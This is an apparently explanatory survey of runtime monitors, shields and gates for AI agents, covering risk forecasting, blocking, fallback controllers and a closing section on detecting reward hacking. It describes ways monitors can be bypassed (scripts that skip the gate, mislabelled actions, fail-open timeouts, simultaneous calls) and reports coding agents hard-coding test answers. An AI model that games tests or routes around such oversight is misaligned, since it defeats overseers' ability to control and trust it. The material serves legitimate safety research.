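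### Twenty possible continuations

TRAC, by Alamdari and colleagues, combines a labelling function with formula progression and can use the agent itself as its predictive model. At each step, it samples several continuations from the language model without carrying out the actions in them, labels the events in each, and counts how many violate the formula.

Suppose the shop's agent has to clear out old records and nobody has approved any deletions. The monitor draws 20 continuations of three steps each. In 13 of them the agent asks the manager for approval, in 4 it keeps reading records, and in 3 it deletes something. The estimated risk is 3/20, or 15%.

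Twenty samples give only a rough estimate. If the true risk were 5%, there would be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the samples contained a deletion. With an alarm threshold of 10%, two violating samples would trigger an alarm. The monitor would then raise an alarm about 26% of the time when the true risk was 5%, and fail to raise one about 7% of the time when it was 20%. Drawing more samples would make the estimate more precise, but 20 continuations of three steps already require 60 extra outputs from the language model for every real step.

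The samples also leave out most of the agent's environment, because TRAC's estimator gives the agent empty inputs after the first sampled step. If a sampled continuation starts with the coding agent running the tests, the agent has to choose its next action without the test results it would have in a real run.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the forecasts with k = 3 in the same three text-based simulations they used to compare TRAC with LLM judges, with 40 runs per method. A high forecast triggered an intervention, such as reminding the agent of the rule. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one type of intervention reduced the violation rate. But the reduction reflects the combined effect of the forecast and the intervention, and a reminder might help even if it were poorly timed.

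### A three-state kitchen

ProbGuard, a system by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, builds its model from recorded runs, so it also works for agents that a monitor cannot query about hypothetical actions. An engineer first writes a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often each state followed each other state. In one of the paper's examples, 31 of 184 steps from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of 16.85%. Together, these probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

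Here is a smaller chain with invented counts, in which the stove is always on:

| Current state | Next: in the kitchen | Next: away | Next: away too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen | 189 of 210 (90%) | 21 of 210 (10%) | 0 |
| Away | 18 of 30 (60%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |

The risk within n steps follows from the risk within n − 1 steps:

r_n(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · r_{n−1}(s′), summed over all next states s′.

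The unsafe state always has risk 1, and the other states have risk 0 when no steps remain. Within one step, the risk from "away" is 10%. Within two steps it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1 = 13%.

| Steps ahead | Risk from "in the kitchen" | Risk from "away" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 14.5% |

ProbGuard normally computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, with no limit on the number of steps, and raises an alarm when this probability falls below a threshold θ. A higher θ is therefore stricter. This method would not work for this small chain because nobody ever turns the stove off, so the robot will eventually stay away too long with probability 1. A usable model needs either a state in which the task has ended safely or a limit on the number of steps.

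The chain also doesn't record how long the robot has been away. The three questions in the paper's version are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. The forecast is the same after one minute away as after nine, although the danger is greater after nine. The engineer could add the question "away for more than five minutes?", but each new question can double the number of states, leaving less data for each. For traffic laws with deadlines, ProbGuard pairs each state with a countdown, so a car with eight seconds left to move off at a green light is in a different state from a car with one second left.

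Sparse data can also make a dangerous step look impossible. To prevent this, ProbGuard can add one to the count of every transition that the engineer has not ruled out. If the robot had never exceeded the limit in 30 steps from "away", the estimate would be 1/33, or about 3%, instead of zero.

### Warnings from thirty runs

ProbGuard was tested on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic. The chain for each scenario was built from 30 recorded simulation runs, and the test measured how many seconds before a violation ProbGuard raised the alarm.

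| Rule broken in the scenario | Warning at θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Stop at a red light | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| Stop at a red light (second scenario) | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Stop at a red light (third scenario) | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| No collision | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| No collision (second scenario) | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
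| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold that also flagged every safe run, so at that threshold the monitor was no more useful than an alarm that is always on. At θ = 0.3 the monitor raised no false alarms, but three of its seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, which is probably too late to do much.

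An older system, REDriver, predicts violations from the margin by which a signal satisfies a formula. At its most sensitive setting, it warned earlier than ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two, and at the same time in the other two. The comparison includes false-alarm rates only for ProbGuard, so it is hard to tell which system predicts better.

The household tests used a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs ended unsafely and 59.38% completed the task. ProbGuard then stopped the robot whenever it raised an alarm. The last two columns compare each setting with the unmonitored runs:

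| θ | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Reduction in unsafe runs | Reduction in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |

If stopping a run only prevented the outcome it would otherwise have had, these columns are roughly the monitor's recall and false-positive rate. Under that assumption, the forecasts distinguished dangerous runs from safe ones only moderately well. The strictest setting prevented almost all unsafe outcomes, mostly by stopping almost every run. Prompting the robot to reconsider, rather than stopping it, let it complete many more tasks.

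With enough recorded runs, ProbGuard's estimate of the probability of staying safe is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the researchers calculate that the driving models need 185 to 1,016 runs and the household models 530 to about 100,000. They used 30, so this guarantee does not cover their results. They present the experiments as a test of whether the monitor is useful with little data.

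The number of runs needed depends partly on how much a small error in one transition can change the long-run forecast. Apollo's models update ten times a second, and the car almost always stays in the same state. Suppose that at each update it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing and a 9 in 100,000 chance of finishing safely. Its long-run crash risk is then 10%. If the crash probability is instead estimated at 2 in 100,000, the forecast rises to 18%. In the driving models, this sensitivity and the added counts together made the bound impractical. ProbGuard therefore uses raw frequencies there, which support a weaker guarantee that covers only the property it checks at run time.

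### Giving the risk as a range

A monitor can also handle sparse data by carrying the uncertainty through to the forecast. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner et al., 2025) mentions verification methods for "robust" and "interval" Markov models, in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in a given range. The range can come from an expert or from data, and a cautious monitor acts on the worst case within it.

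In the kitchen example, the robot exceeded the time limit in 3 of 30 steps from "away". A standard 95% confidence interval for that probability runs from about 2% to 27%. If the chance of remaining away is fixed at 30% and the chance of returning makes up the difference, the risk within three steps is between 3% and 39%, compared with the single estimate of 14.5%. With an alarm threshold of 20%, a monitor would raise an alarm if it used the worst case but not if it used the single estimate.

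Such a monitor will raise many false alarms until it has more data. With ten times as many steps and the same proportions, the range would narrow to roughly 10% to 20%. The interval covers only the uncertainty from a small sample. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a model learned from data may still misrepresent reality, especially if the data came from a simulator.

### Using the agent's own estimates

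Many reinforcement-learning agents calculate a Q-value for each available action, which is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, predict violations from these numbers instead of from camera images or positions. Their monitor treats two situations as the same abstract state if, for every action a, the Q-values round up to the same multiple of a chosen width d:

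⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉.

With d = 0.2, Q-values of 1.31 and 1.39 fall in the same group and 1.41 falls in the next. In a highway-driving task, this grouping reduced 115,730 recorded situations to 136 abstract states.

SMARLA represents a run by the set of abstract states that have appeared so far. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimates the probability that the run will end in a violation. The researchers trained it on 2,200 to 4,000 labelled runs per task, more than 200 of which contained violations. SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% interval around the average passes 50%. The interval is based on how much the trees disagree, so adding more trees tends to narrow it without any new evidence about the agent.

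The test used 1,000 new runs of each of three standard tasks. In one task, Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and must not leave the track. In another, Mountain-Car, it must build up speed to climb a hill without crossing the left border.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 |
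| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 |

The highway task is the hardest of the three because it involves other cars and the agent can observe only those nearby. These counts imply a precision of about 47% on this task. Zolfagharian and colleagues report a precision above 96%, but their figure is an average over safe and unsafe runs, weighted by the number of each, and about 94% of the runs were safe. Counting how often each abstract state appeared, rather than only whether it appeared, improved the predictions later in a run but raised the number of false alarms to 67.

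In all three tasks a violation also reduced the agent's reward, so danger was likely to affect the Q-values. But the CoastRunners boat earned a high score while it burned, so its Q-values would probably have been high as it circled the lagoon. A classifier could still learn that a certain pattern of high Q-values goes with bad outcomes, but only if someone had labelled those outcomes as bad.

### Precision of 85.9% and 16.0%

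Agents built on language models usually have no Q-values, but their traces contain a limited number of activities, such as searching, editing and submitting. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) turns recorded runs into an automaton with one state per activity, plus a starting state. The automaton has a transition wherever one activity followed another, but leaves out most transitions that occurred only once. The automata for the paper's 12 datasets had 7 to 43 states.

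One of the monitors uses the automaton to predict whether an agent will fail at its task, not whether it will break a rule. Its main signal is the cycle rate, which measures how much the agent loops. On SWE-agent, a set of software-repair runs, the monitor had 85.9% precision and raised its alarms on average about a third of the way through a run. On SWE-smith, a synthetic set of similar tasks, its precision was 16.0%.

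Most of this gap comes from differences in how often the agents failed. Lift is the monitor's precision divided by the failure rate, so a monitor that flagged runs at random would have a lift of about 1. The last three failure rates below are the reported precision divided by the reported lift.

| Dataset | Runs that failed | Precision | Recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 84.3% | 85.9% | 95.5% | 1.02 |
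| τ²-bench, airline service | about 60% | 76.0% | 79.2% | 1.27 |
| τ²-bench, retail service | about 33% | 31.0% | 60.0% | 0.95 |
| SWE-smith | about 16% | 16.0% | 100% | 1.00 |

On SWE-smith the monitor flagged essentially every run. It did little better on SWE-agent, where, judging from the figures, it flagged 95.5% of the failed runs and about 84% of the successful ones. Flagging every run there would have given an F1 score of 0.914, slightly higher than the monitor's 0.904. Cho and colleagues attribute the poor results on SWE-smith and the retail tasks to automata that are too coarse for the cycle rate to separate failures from successes. Coarse automata may explain those results, but they don't explain the high precision on SWE-agent, which the monitor would have had almost regardless of its predictions.

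More loops can signal failure, but not on every kind of task. With a much stricter threshold on the cycle rate alone, the monitor reached 95.6% precision on SWE-agent, well above the failure rate, but caught only 38.9% of failures. Failed SWE-agent runs had about twice as many loops as successful ones, whereas on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, successful runs had more loops than failed ones.

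### Widening a forecast by its past errors

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to a forecast without requiring the forecasting program to be accurate. Lindemann and colleagues apply it to the margin of a signal temporal logic formula, which is positive when the signal satisfies the rule. Suppose a robot must stay more than 5 metres from people, and a program predicts its path for the next ten seconds. Let ρ̂ be the margin on the predicted path and ρ the margin that the robot will actually achieve. The error R = ρ̂ − ρ is positive if the forecast was too optimistic. The monitor's designers calculate a safety allowance C as follows:

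1. They collect n past runs that they did not use to train the forecasting program, and compute R for each.
2. They sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. They choose an acceptable failure rate δ and compute p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉.
4. They set C to the p-th smallest error.

With 19 past runs and δ = 10%, p is 18, so C is the second-largest error. If the new run comes from the same source as the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest past error is therefore at least 18/20, or 90%. In general,

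Pr(ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C) ≥ 1 − δ.

If C is 1.2 metres and the predicted margin is 2 metres, the lower bound on the true margin is 0.8 metres and the monitor clears the run. If the predicted margin is 0.9 metres, the lower bound is −0.3 metres, and the monitor cannot clear the run even though the predicted path obeys the rule. A less accurate forecasting program results in a larger C, so the monitor clears fewer runs. When there are too few past runs, p exceeds n and no finite allowance is enough. A 5% failure rate requires at least 19 past runs, and a 1% rate at least 99.

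The guarantee is that in at most a fraction δ of all runs, the monitor clears the run and the run then violates the rule. If δ is 5% and the monitor clears only 10% of runs, up to half of the cleared runs could still violate the rule. Because the guarantee is an average over all runs, the forecasts can also fail much more often at night than in daylight and still meet it. The guarantee applies to a single check at a time chosen in advance, so a monitor that repeats the check every second has more chances to be wrong.

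Lindemann and colleagues tested the method with δ = 5% on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. The error was within the allowance in 96 of 100 test runs, and every run that the monitor cleared satisfied the rule. They also tested the method on two controllers for keeping a simulated car in its lane through a long turn. The error was within the allowance in 95 of 100 runs for each controller, and the monitor wrongly cleared one run.

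They also describe an indirect version, which puts an allowance around each predicted position and assumes the worst case within those allowances. This shows which part of a rule is at risk, but it has to divide δ among the future steps. The F-16 forecast covered 200 steps, so each step was allowed a failure rate of only 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 past runs. They had 5,680 runs for the aircraft but only 200 for each car controller, so they used only the direct version for the car.

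All of this depends on Lindemann and colleagues' assumption that the past runs and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. A software update, an unfamiliar road or an attacker can break this assumption, and the monitor will keep reporting a 5% failure rate that no longer holds. The monitor's own interventions can also break the assumption, because they change how later runs unfold.

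### Checking whether the model still fits

Henzinger and colleagues propose a second monitor that checks the model behind such predictions. They call this alignment monitoring, where "alignment" means agreement between a model and the system it describes, not between an AI system and human intentions. At each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next state, and the monitor scores this prediction against the state that occurs. One suitable score is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, counting the state that occurred as 1 and all others as 0.

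In the kitchen example, the prediction from "away" is 60% kitchen, 30% still away and 10% away too long. If the robot returns to the kitchen, the score is (0.6 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. If it stays away, the score is 0.86, and if it exceeds the limit, 1.26. A lower score is better. If the probabilities are right, the average score from this state will be about 0.54. If a software update slows the robot so that it returns only 30% of the time and stays away 60% of the time, the average rises to about 0.72.

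The monitor computes an interval around the average score. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the interval contains the true expected average at every step of the run, so an operator can check it at any time without weakening the guarantee. The method doesn't require the system to be a Markov chain or its behaviour to stay constant.

An average score means little without a comparison, because even a perfect model scores badly on a system that is hard to predict. A differential version of the monitor therefore scores two models on the same observations and reports which one predicts better. Henzinger and colleagues tested it on eight standard Markov chains by comparing corrupted models with the true one. When they inverted the probabilities, so that likely steps became unlikely, the monitor identified the worse model after about 29 to 52 observations on average. When they only added a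 little random noise, it needed about 71 to 105 observations on five of the chains and reached no decision within 1,000 on the other three. In deployment nobody has the true model, so the monitor would have to compare against an older, trusted model or a baseline that gives every next state the same probability.

The average covers every score since the monitor started. If the robot's software changes after 10,000 steps with good scores, the new errors at first have little effect on the average. An operator who knows about the change could restart the monitor.

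Some errors in a model also matter more than others. In one of the paper's examples, the model contains a group of safe states that the system supposedly can never leave, and puts the probability of staying safe forever at 90%. In reality, the system can leave the group through a rare transition, and the true probability is zero. With a weighted version of the monitor, engineers can give more weight to predictions about such exits and less to harmless surprises within the group. In a simulation of this example, the weighted monitor detected the mismatch earlier than the ordinary one.

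## What happens after an alarm

The shop's monitor detects that the coding agent is about to delete order 4417, and nobody has approved. What it can do next depends on how long the deletion can wait and how much of the system it controls. These are the usual responses, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Response | What happens | Time it needs | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The monitor records the alarm for later review | None, since the record can follow the action | Access to the trace |
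| Ask a person | The action waits for an answer | Minutes or hours | Power to hold the action |
| Re-prompt | The agent receives a message and chooses again | Another model call | Power to hold the action and add to the agent's input |
| Draw another action | The agent proposes several actions and the least risky goes ahead | Several model calls | Power to sample from the agent and discard its proposals |
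| Switch to a fallback | A trusted controller chooses instead | Enough warning for the fallback to work | A second controller and a switch |
| Block | The action never takes effect, and the run continues | A verdict before the action | Power to hold the action |
| Stop | The run ends | A verdict before the harm | Power to shut the agent down |

AgenticRV, the software that connects agents to different kinds of monitors, can hold some tool calls until its monitors return a verdict. Its other connections only report actions that have already happened, so, as Ferrando points out, a monitor on one of them cannot block those actions. It could request that order 4417 be restored from a backup, but that would not undo an email sent to the wrong customer.

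A monitor may also crash or respond too late. A fail-open system then lets the action through, while a fail-closed system blocks it. If the shop's monitor crashes overnight, a fail-closed system delays the clear-out until morning, whereas a fail-open one may let the agent delete records without approval. The choice is harder for a moving car because blocking its steering commands does not stop it.

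### When blocking prevents every violation

Ferrando gives conditions under which blocking is enough to enforce a safety property. Let L be the set of acceptable sequences of completed actions. The empty sequence is in L, and so is every beginning of a sequence in L. If u is the sequence completed so far and x is the proposed action, the monitor should release x only if ux is in L. The completed sequence never leaves L if four conditions hold:

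1. Every effect passes through a gate, a point where the system holds each action until it has a verdict.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so u is still accurate when x takes effect.
3. A monitor whose answer the gate must wait for rejects every x that would take the sequence out of L.
4. A rejection or a failure to answer stops the action from taking effect.

The proof is by induction. The run starts with the empty sequence, which is in L. A blocked action leaves the sequence unchanged, and a released action extends it to another sequence in L.

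These conditions are easy to break by accident. The shop's agent might run a script that connects directly to the database and bypasses the gate. The labelling function might label a deletion as a read, and the monitor would then approve it. A fail-open timeout breaks the last condition.

Simultaneous actions cause a less obvious failure. Suppose the agent is allowed to delete at most 100 records a day and has deleted 99. If it sends two deletions at once, the monitor may check both against the count of 99 and release both, for a total of 101. Logging the events in the right order does not prevent this. The system has to check and release each action as one indivisible step, or someone has to show that simultaneous actions cannot break this particular rule.

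The result covers only allowing and blocking. If the gate replaces an action with another, the monitor must check the replacement too.

### A blocked attempt still happened

After the gate blocks the deletion of order 4417, the agent asks the manager, receives approval and tries again. A monitor that treats attempted deletions as deletions has already returned "violated" for ¬delete U approve, and a final verdict never changes. If the gate blocks everything while the verdict is "violated", the agent can do nothing more:

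| Event | Monitor of all attempts | Check of the current request |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to delete order 4417 | Violated, so blocked | Not approved, so blocked |
| Manager approves | Still violated | Approval recorded |
| Agent tries again | Still violated, so blocked | Allowed |
| Agent runs the tests | Still violated, so blocked | Allowed |

The monitor of attempts correctly reports a violation, because the agent did try to delete a record without approval, but that isn't evidence that the later actions are unsafe. Blocking them anyway, which Ferrando calls fail-stop behaviour, makes sense if the shop wants any attempted violation to end the task. Otherwise, the gate should check whether the current request would break the rule, given the actions completed so far. A separate audit monitor can record the attempt.

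Resetting the monitor after each block erases history that the monitor still needs. If the manager had approved order 4417 and the monitor then blocked the agent from deleting 4418, the reset would erase the approval for 4417. A reset could also erase the record that the manager had withdrawn an approval.

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) remove a rejected call from the monitored trace and keep the rest. In Ferrando's experiments, the gate likewise released legitimate reports after it had blocked secret ones. However, the monitor there required approval within the last six steps and counted every attempt as a step, even a blocked one, so an agent that kept retrying a blocked action could make its own approval expire.

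### A shield for a water tank

Checking only whether the next action breaks a rule can be too late. A car that must not drive off a cliff has to brake well before the edge. A shield therefore calculates in advance which actions could make a violation unavoidable.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrated the method with a hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and learns to keep energy use low. The water level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The researchers built the shield in these steps:

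1. They wrote a simple model of how the level can change under each action. It contained no probabilities and no information about energy use.
2. They turned the rules into an automaton that also tracks how long the valve has been in its present position.
3. They combined the model and the automaton into a game with 602 states. The agent chooses the valve position, and the environment chooses any flow that the model allows.
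4. A program solved the game backwards. It marked the states that already broke a rule, then the states where the environment could force the game into a marked state whatever the agent did. It repeated this until it found no more.
5. The unmarked states form the winning region, W. At each state, the shield allows only actions that keep the game in W.

In symbols, the allowed set in game state g with observation l is {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}, where δ gives the next state. For the tank, the critical levels can be checked by hand by assuming the worst possible flow:

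| Action | Level now (litres) | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the valve | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Allows |
| Close the valve | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Forbids |
| Open the valve | 93 | 95 | 97 | 99 | Allows |
| Open the valve | 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 | Forbids |

A monitor that checked only one second ahead would let the agent close the valve at 3 litres. By the time the tank was one second from running dry, the three-second rule would prevent the agent from reopening the valve.

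A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or let it choose and replace the action only if it is forbidden. Replacement also works with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then produce a violation.

All of this depends on the model being accurate. If 2 litres could flow out each second but the model assumed less, closing the valve at 4 litres could empty the tank in two seconds, and the shield would allow it. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for a model the main drawback of their method, but think it unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment. The web is much harder to model than a water tank, which is probably why monitors for language-model agents more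 often check each proposed call against the history.

### Shields that change during a run

The water-tank shield is fixed and enforces only safety properties. A safety shield can keep a simulated lunar lander from crashing but cannot make it land on the pad. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built shields that also enforce liveness properties, such as "keep returning to the charging station", and that operators can adjust while the agent runs.

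Their method works with policies that give each action a probability. Using a map of the possible moves, a program works out in advance how the shield should change those probabilities:

- It sets the probability to zero for actions that would make the objective impossible.
- It lowers the probability of actions that the agent must eventually stop taking, a little more each time the agent takes one.
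- It raises the probability of actions that the agent must keep taking, a little more each time the agent passes up the chance.

The shield gives an action of the last type a new weight of μ(a) + γn, where μ(a) is the policy's original probability for that action, n is the number of chances missed since the agent last took such an action, and γ sets the strength of enforcement. The shield then rescales the weights to sum to one, removes any action whose share is at most a threshold θ, and rescales again.

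For example, a robot at a junction might turn towards its charger with probability 5% and carry on working with probability 95%. With γ = 0.1, five missed chances raise the weight of turning to 0.55 and the total weight to 1.5, so the robot turns with probability 37%. If θ is 10%, the robot is certain to turn after 85 missed chances in a row, because carrying on's share of the total weight has fallen to the threshold. With γ = 1, nine missed chances are enough.

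An operator can therefore increase γ when the battery is low, add an objective, or mark an action as unavailable when a motor fails, without retraining the policy.

Anand and colleagues tested the shields on 383 random grids with robots trained to collect rewards. As γ increased, the robots visited the required region more often but collected less reward. The loss was steeper when the region was far from the rewards. For a similar reward, the shielded robots visited the region much more often than robots whose choices the researchers had made more random.

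The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions, such as the objective being achievable from every state, a small enough γ keeps the expected reward as close as desired to the original. But a small γ also makes visits to the charger rare, so a robot whose battery lasts an hour still needs a deadline for recharging.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

Engineers of aircraft and vehicles can instead pair a complex controller with a simple one that they have proved safe. The system switches to the simple controller when a monitor detects danger. This approach is often called runtime assurance. The monitor for TaxiNet, the runway-steering network, used a similar arrangement. In *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), Bloem, Jensen and colleagues compare runtime assurance with their own shields. A program generates both a shield's safe behaviour and its switching rule from the specification.

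The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent the violation. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second whose simple controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch when a stationary obstacle is about 35 metres away.

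A fallback that can only brake rules out steering around an obstacle, which the learned controller might have been able to do. A shield could allow both braking and steering, but building it would require modeling the steering and solving a much larger game. The fallback is easier to certify than the shield but leaves the agent fewer choices.

Returning control is also difficult, because the shield can observe the faulty system's outputs but not its internal state. Bloem and colleagues start with several models of what might have gone wrong. They discard each model that the system's later outputs contradict, and return control once the remaining models all give the same current state as the shield. If the system has only one brief fault, and one of the models covers it, some of their shields guarantee a return within a fixed time. For some specifications no such shield exists, and covering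 every possible fault can require exponentially many models.

### TRAC's three interventions

For a language-model agent, the fallback is usually another language model, which nobody has proved safe. Alamdari and colleagues included a fallback of this kind among the three interventions that TRAC's risk forecasts could trigger:

- **Resampling.** The agent proposes five outputs, and TRAC keeps the one with the fewest predicted violations.
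- **A reminder.** TRAC adds the part of the rule that the agent still has to satisfy to the prompt, in plain language, and tells the agent to check that it complies.
- **Substitution.** A copy of the same model chooses the next action. Its prompt contains the rules but not the task.

Resampling works only if the agent sometimes proposes an acceptable action. If the agent makes five independent proposals, all five will break a rule about 0.2% of the time when each has a 30% chance of doing so, and 59% of the time when each has a 90% chance.

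Violation rates fell in all three of TRAC's test simulations. The size of the drop depended on the model and the simulation, so a developer would need to test which intervention suits a particular agent. The agents' cumulative reward, which measured progress on the task, did not fall significantly, although a small loss could easily go undetected with 40 runs per method.

The agents already received the rules at every step, so the reminder emphasized them at the right moment but added no new information. The researchers also chose models that could do the tasks but still broke rules fairly often, and an agent that seldom breaks rules has less to gain from a reminder.

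### What intervention costs

The main objection to intervening is that it makes agents less useful, by preventing good actions or by putting agents in situations their training did not cover. The strongest evidence against this objection comes from Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, which checks each proposed tool call against temporal rules and can block it, redirect it to a safer action or escalate it to a person. The agent then receives a message that names the rule and, where possible, suggests what to do next, such as checking the refund policy before issuing a refund.

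Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. The rules permit some of the tasks and forbid others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
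| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Enforcement barely reduced task success here, although in healthcare success fell from 90% to 83% because some agents gave up after a block instead of trying again. By contrast, putting the rules in the agent's prompt made it refuse many legitimate requests. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks, whereas ContrAgent's success rate stayed at 77% or higher regardless of the number of constraints. With a weaker model as the agent, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. However, the benchmark suits ContrAgent because it comes with explicit rules that the researchers could compile directly.

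Recorded runs provide little evidence about this objection. Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo's attacks on GPT-4o. ContrAgent reduced successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, and task completion fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. But a replay is accurate only up to the first block, because the recording doesn't show what the agent would have tried next. The researchers therefore counted a blocked attack as prevented and a blocked legitimate task as failed.

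Bloem and colleagues ran their experiment live. An agent controlled every car behind the leader in a simulated line of cars and earned more reward for keeping them close together. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each number of cars.

| Cars | Crashes without a shield | Average reward without a shield | Average reward with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 |
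| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 |

With the shield, no car crashed. A crash ended the run and any further reward, so the shield raised the average reward where crashes were common. With four cars, it prevented 13 crashes but reduced the reward by 36%. The shield had to allow for the leader braking hard from full speed to a stop, which rarely happened because the leader chose its acceleration at random.

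These agents had trained without the shield, so it could have put them in unfamiliar states. They still earned more than agents that had the shield during training as well, for every number of cars. This is some evidence against the worry about unfamiliar states, but Bloem and colleagues say the effect needs more experiments. In Alshiekh and colleagues' four test domains, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and they learned to run the water tank well in much less time. But those agents had the shield throughout training, so their results do not show how an agent copes with a shield it has not trained with.

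Interventions that simply stop the agent have a clearer drawback. In ProbGuard's household tests, the strictest setting also kept the robot from completing most of its tasks.

A shield can also be slow. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) used a shield to check every action of five trained navigation policies. The shield reduced collision rates from 0.2%–0.6% to zero, but the policies took 31 to 40 times as long to run. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

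Corsi and colleagues therefore propose running the shield only where the policy might be unsafe. Their method divides the possible inputs into regions, uses sampling to find regions that look safe, and then tries to prove each one safe with a formal verifier. The shield stays off in the regions it proves safe. The proofs apply only to the network the verifier checked, so engineers would have to repeat them after retraining the policy.

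## Detecting reward hacking in finished and running tasks

Shields and gates need a written condition, but an agent can cheat without breaking one, as the coding agent does with its lookup of expected answers. The reward does not reveal the cheating either, because the lookup earns the same reward as the honest repair. A detector therefore needs other evidence, and researchers have tried five kinds:

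| Evidence | What goes in | What comes out | Hacks it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden operations | A log of file changes or commands | An alarm at a forbidden operation | Hacks that use only permitted operations, such as the lookup |
| A second measure | The finished work, plus tests the agent never had | Pass or fail on the hidden tests | Shortcuts that also pass the hidden tests, and attempts that fail the visible ones |
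| An LLM judge's reading | The task and the final code, or the whole run | A label, often with a reason | Hacks that resemble poor engineering or that the user accepted |
| Written reasoning | The text the agent writes before it acts | A label for a step or a run | Hacks that the reasoning omits or explains away |
| Internal activations | Numbers the model computes while it writes | A score for a token, a step or a run | Kinds of hack unlike those in the detector's training data |

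Detection methods also differ in how early they can catch reward hacking. A file check can raise an alarm as soon as the agent edits a monitored file, and a monitor of the agent's reasoning or activations can sometimes raise one before the agent acts, but hidden tests can only be run once the work is finished.

### Three detectors on 154 problems

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared a file check, hidden tests and LLM judges with human review. They gave each agent 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each problem came in a folder with the problem statement, a solution file, the test cases and the script that ran them, all of which the agent could edit. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent.

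The agents tested were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge received only the problem and the final solution file. It classified each solution as reward hacking, a legitimate attempt, or a heuristic (a partial method that happens to suit the tests). One heuristic solved small inputs by brute force and returned a fixed answer for large ones. A person reviewed the runs the detectors flagged.

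Blatant cheating was rare when the tests were fair. On the 145 problems with fair tests, Claude hard-coded answers three times, Codex once and Gemini never. The other nine problems had tests that were wrong or that accepted only one of several correct answers. The three agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 runs on those problems.

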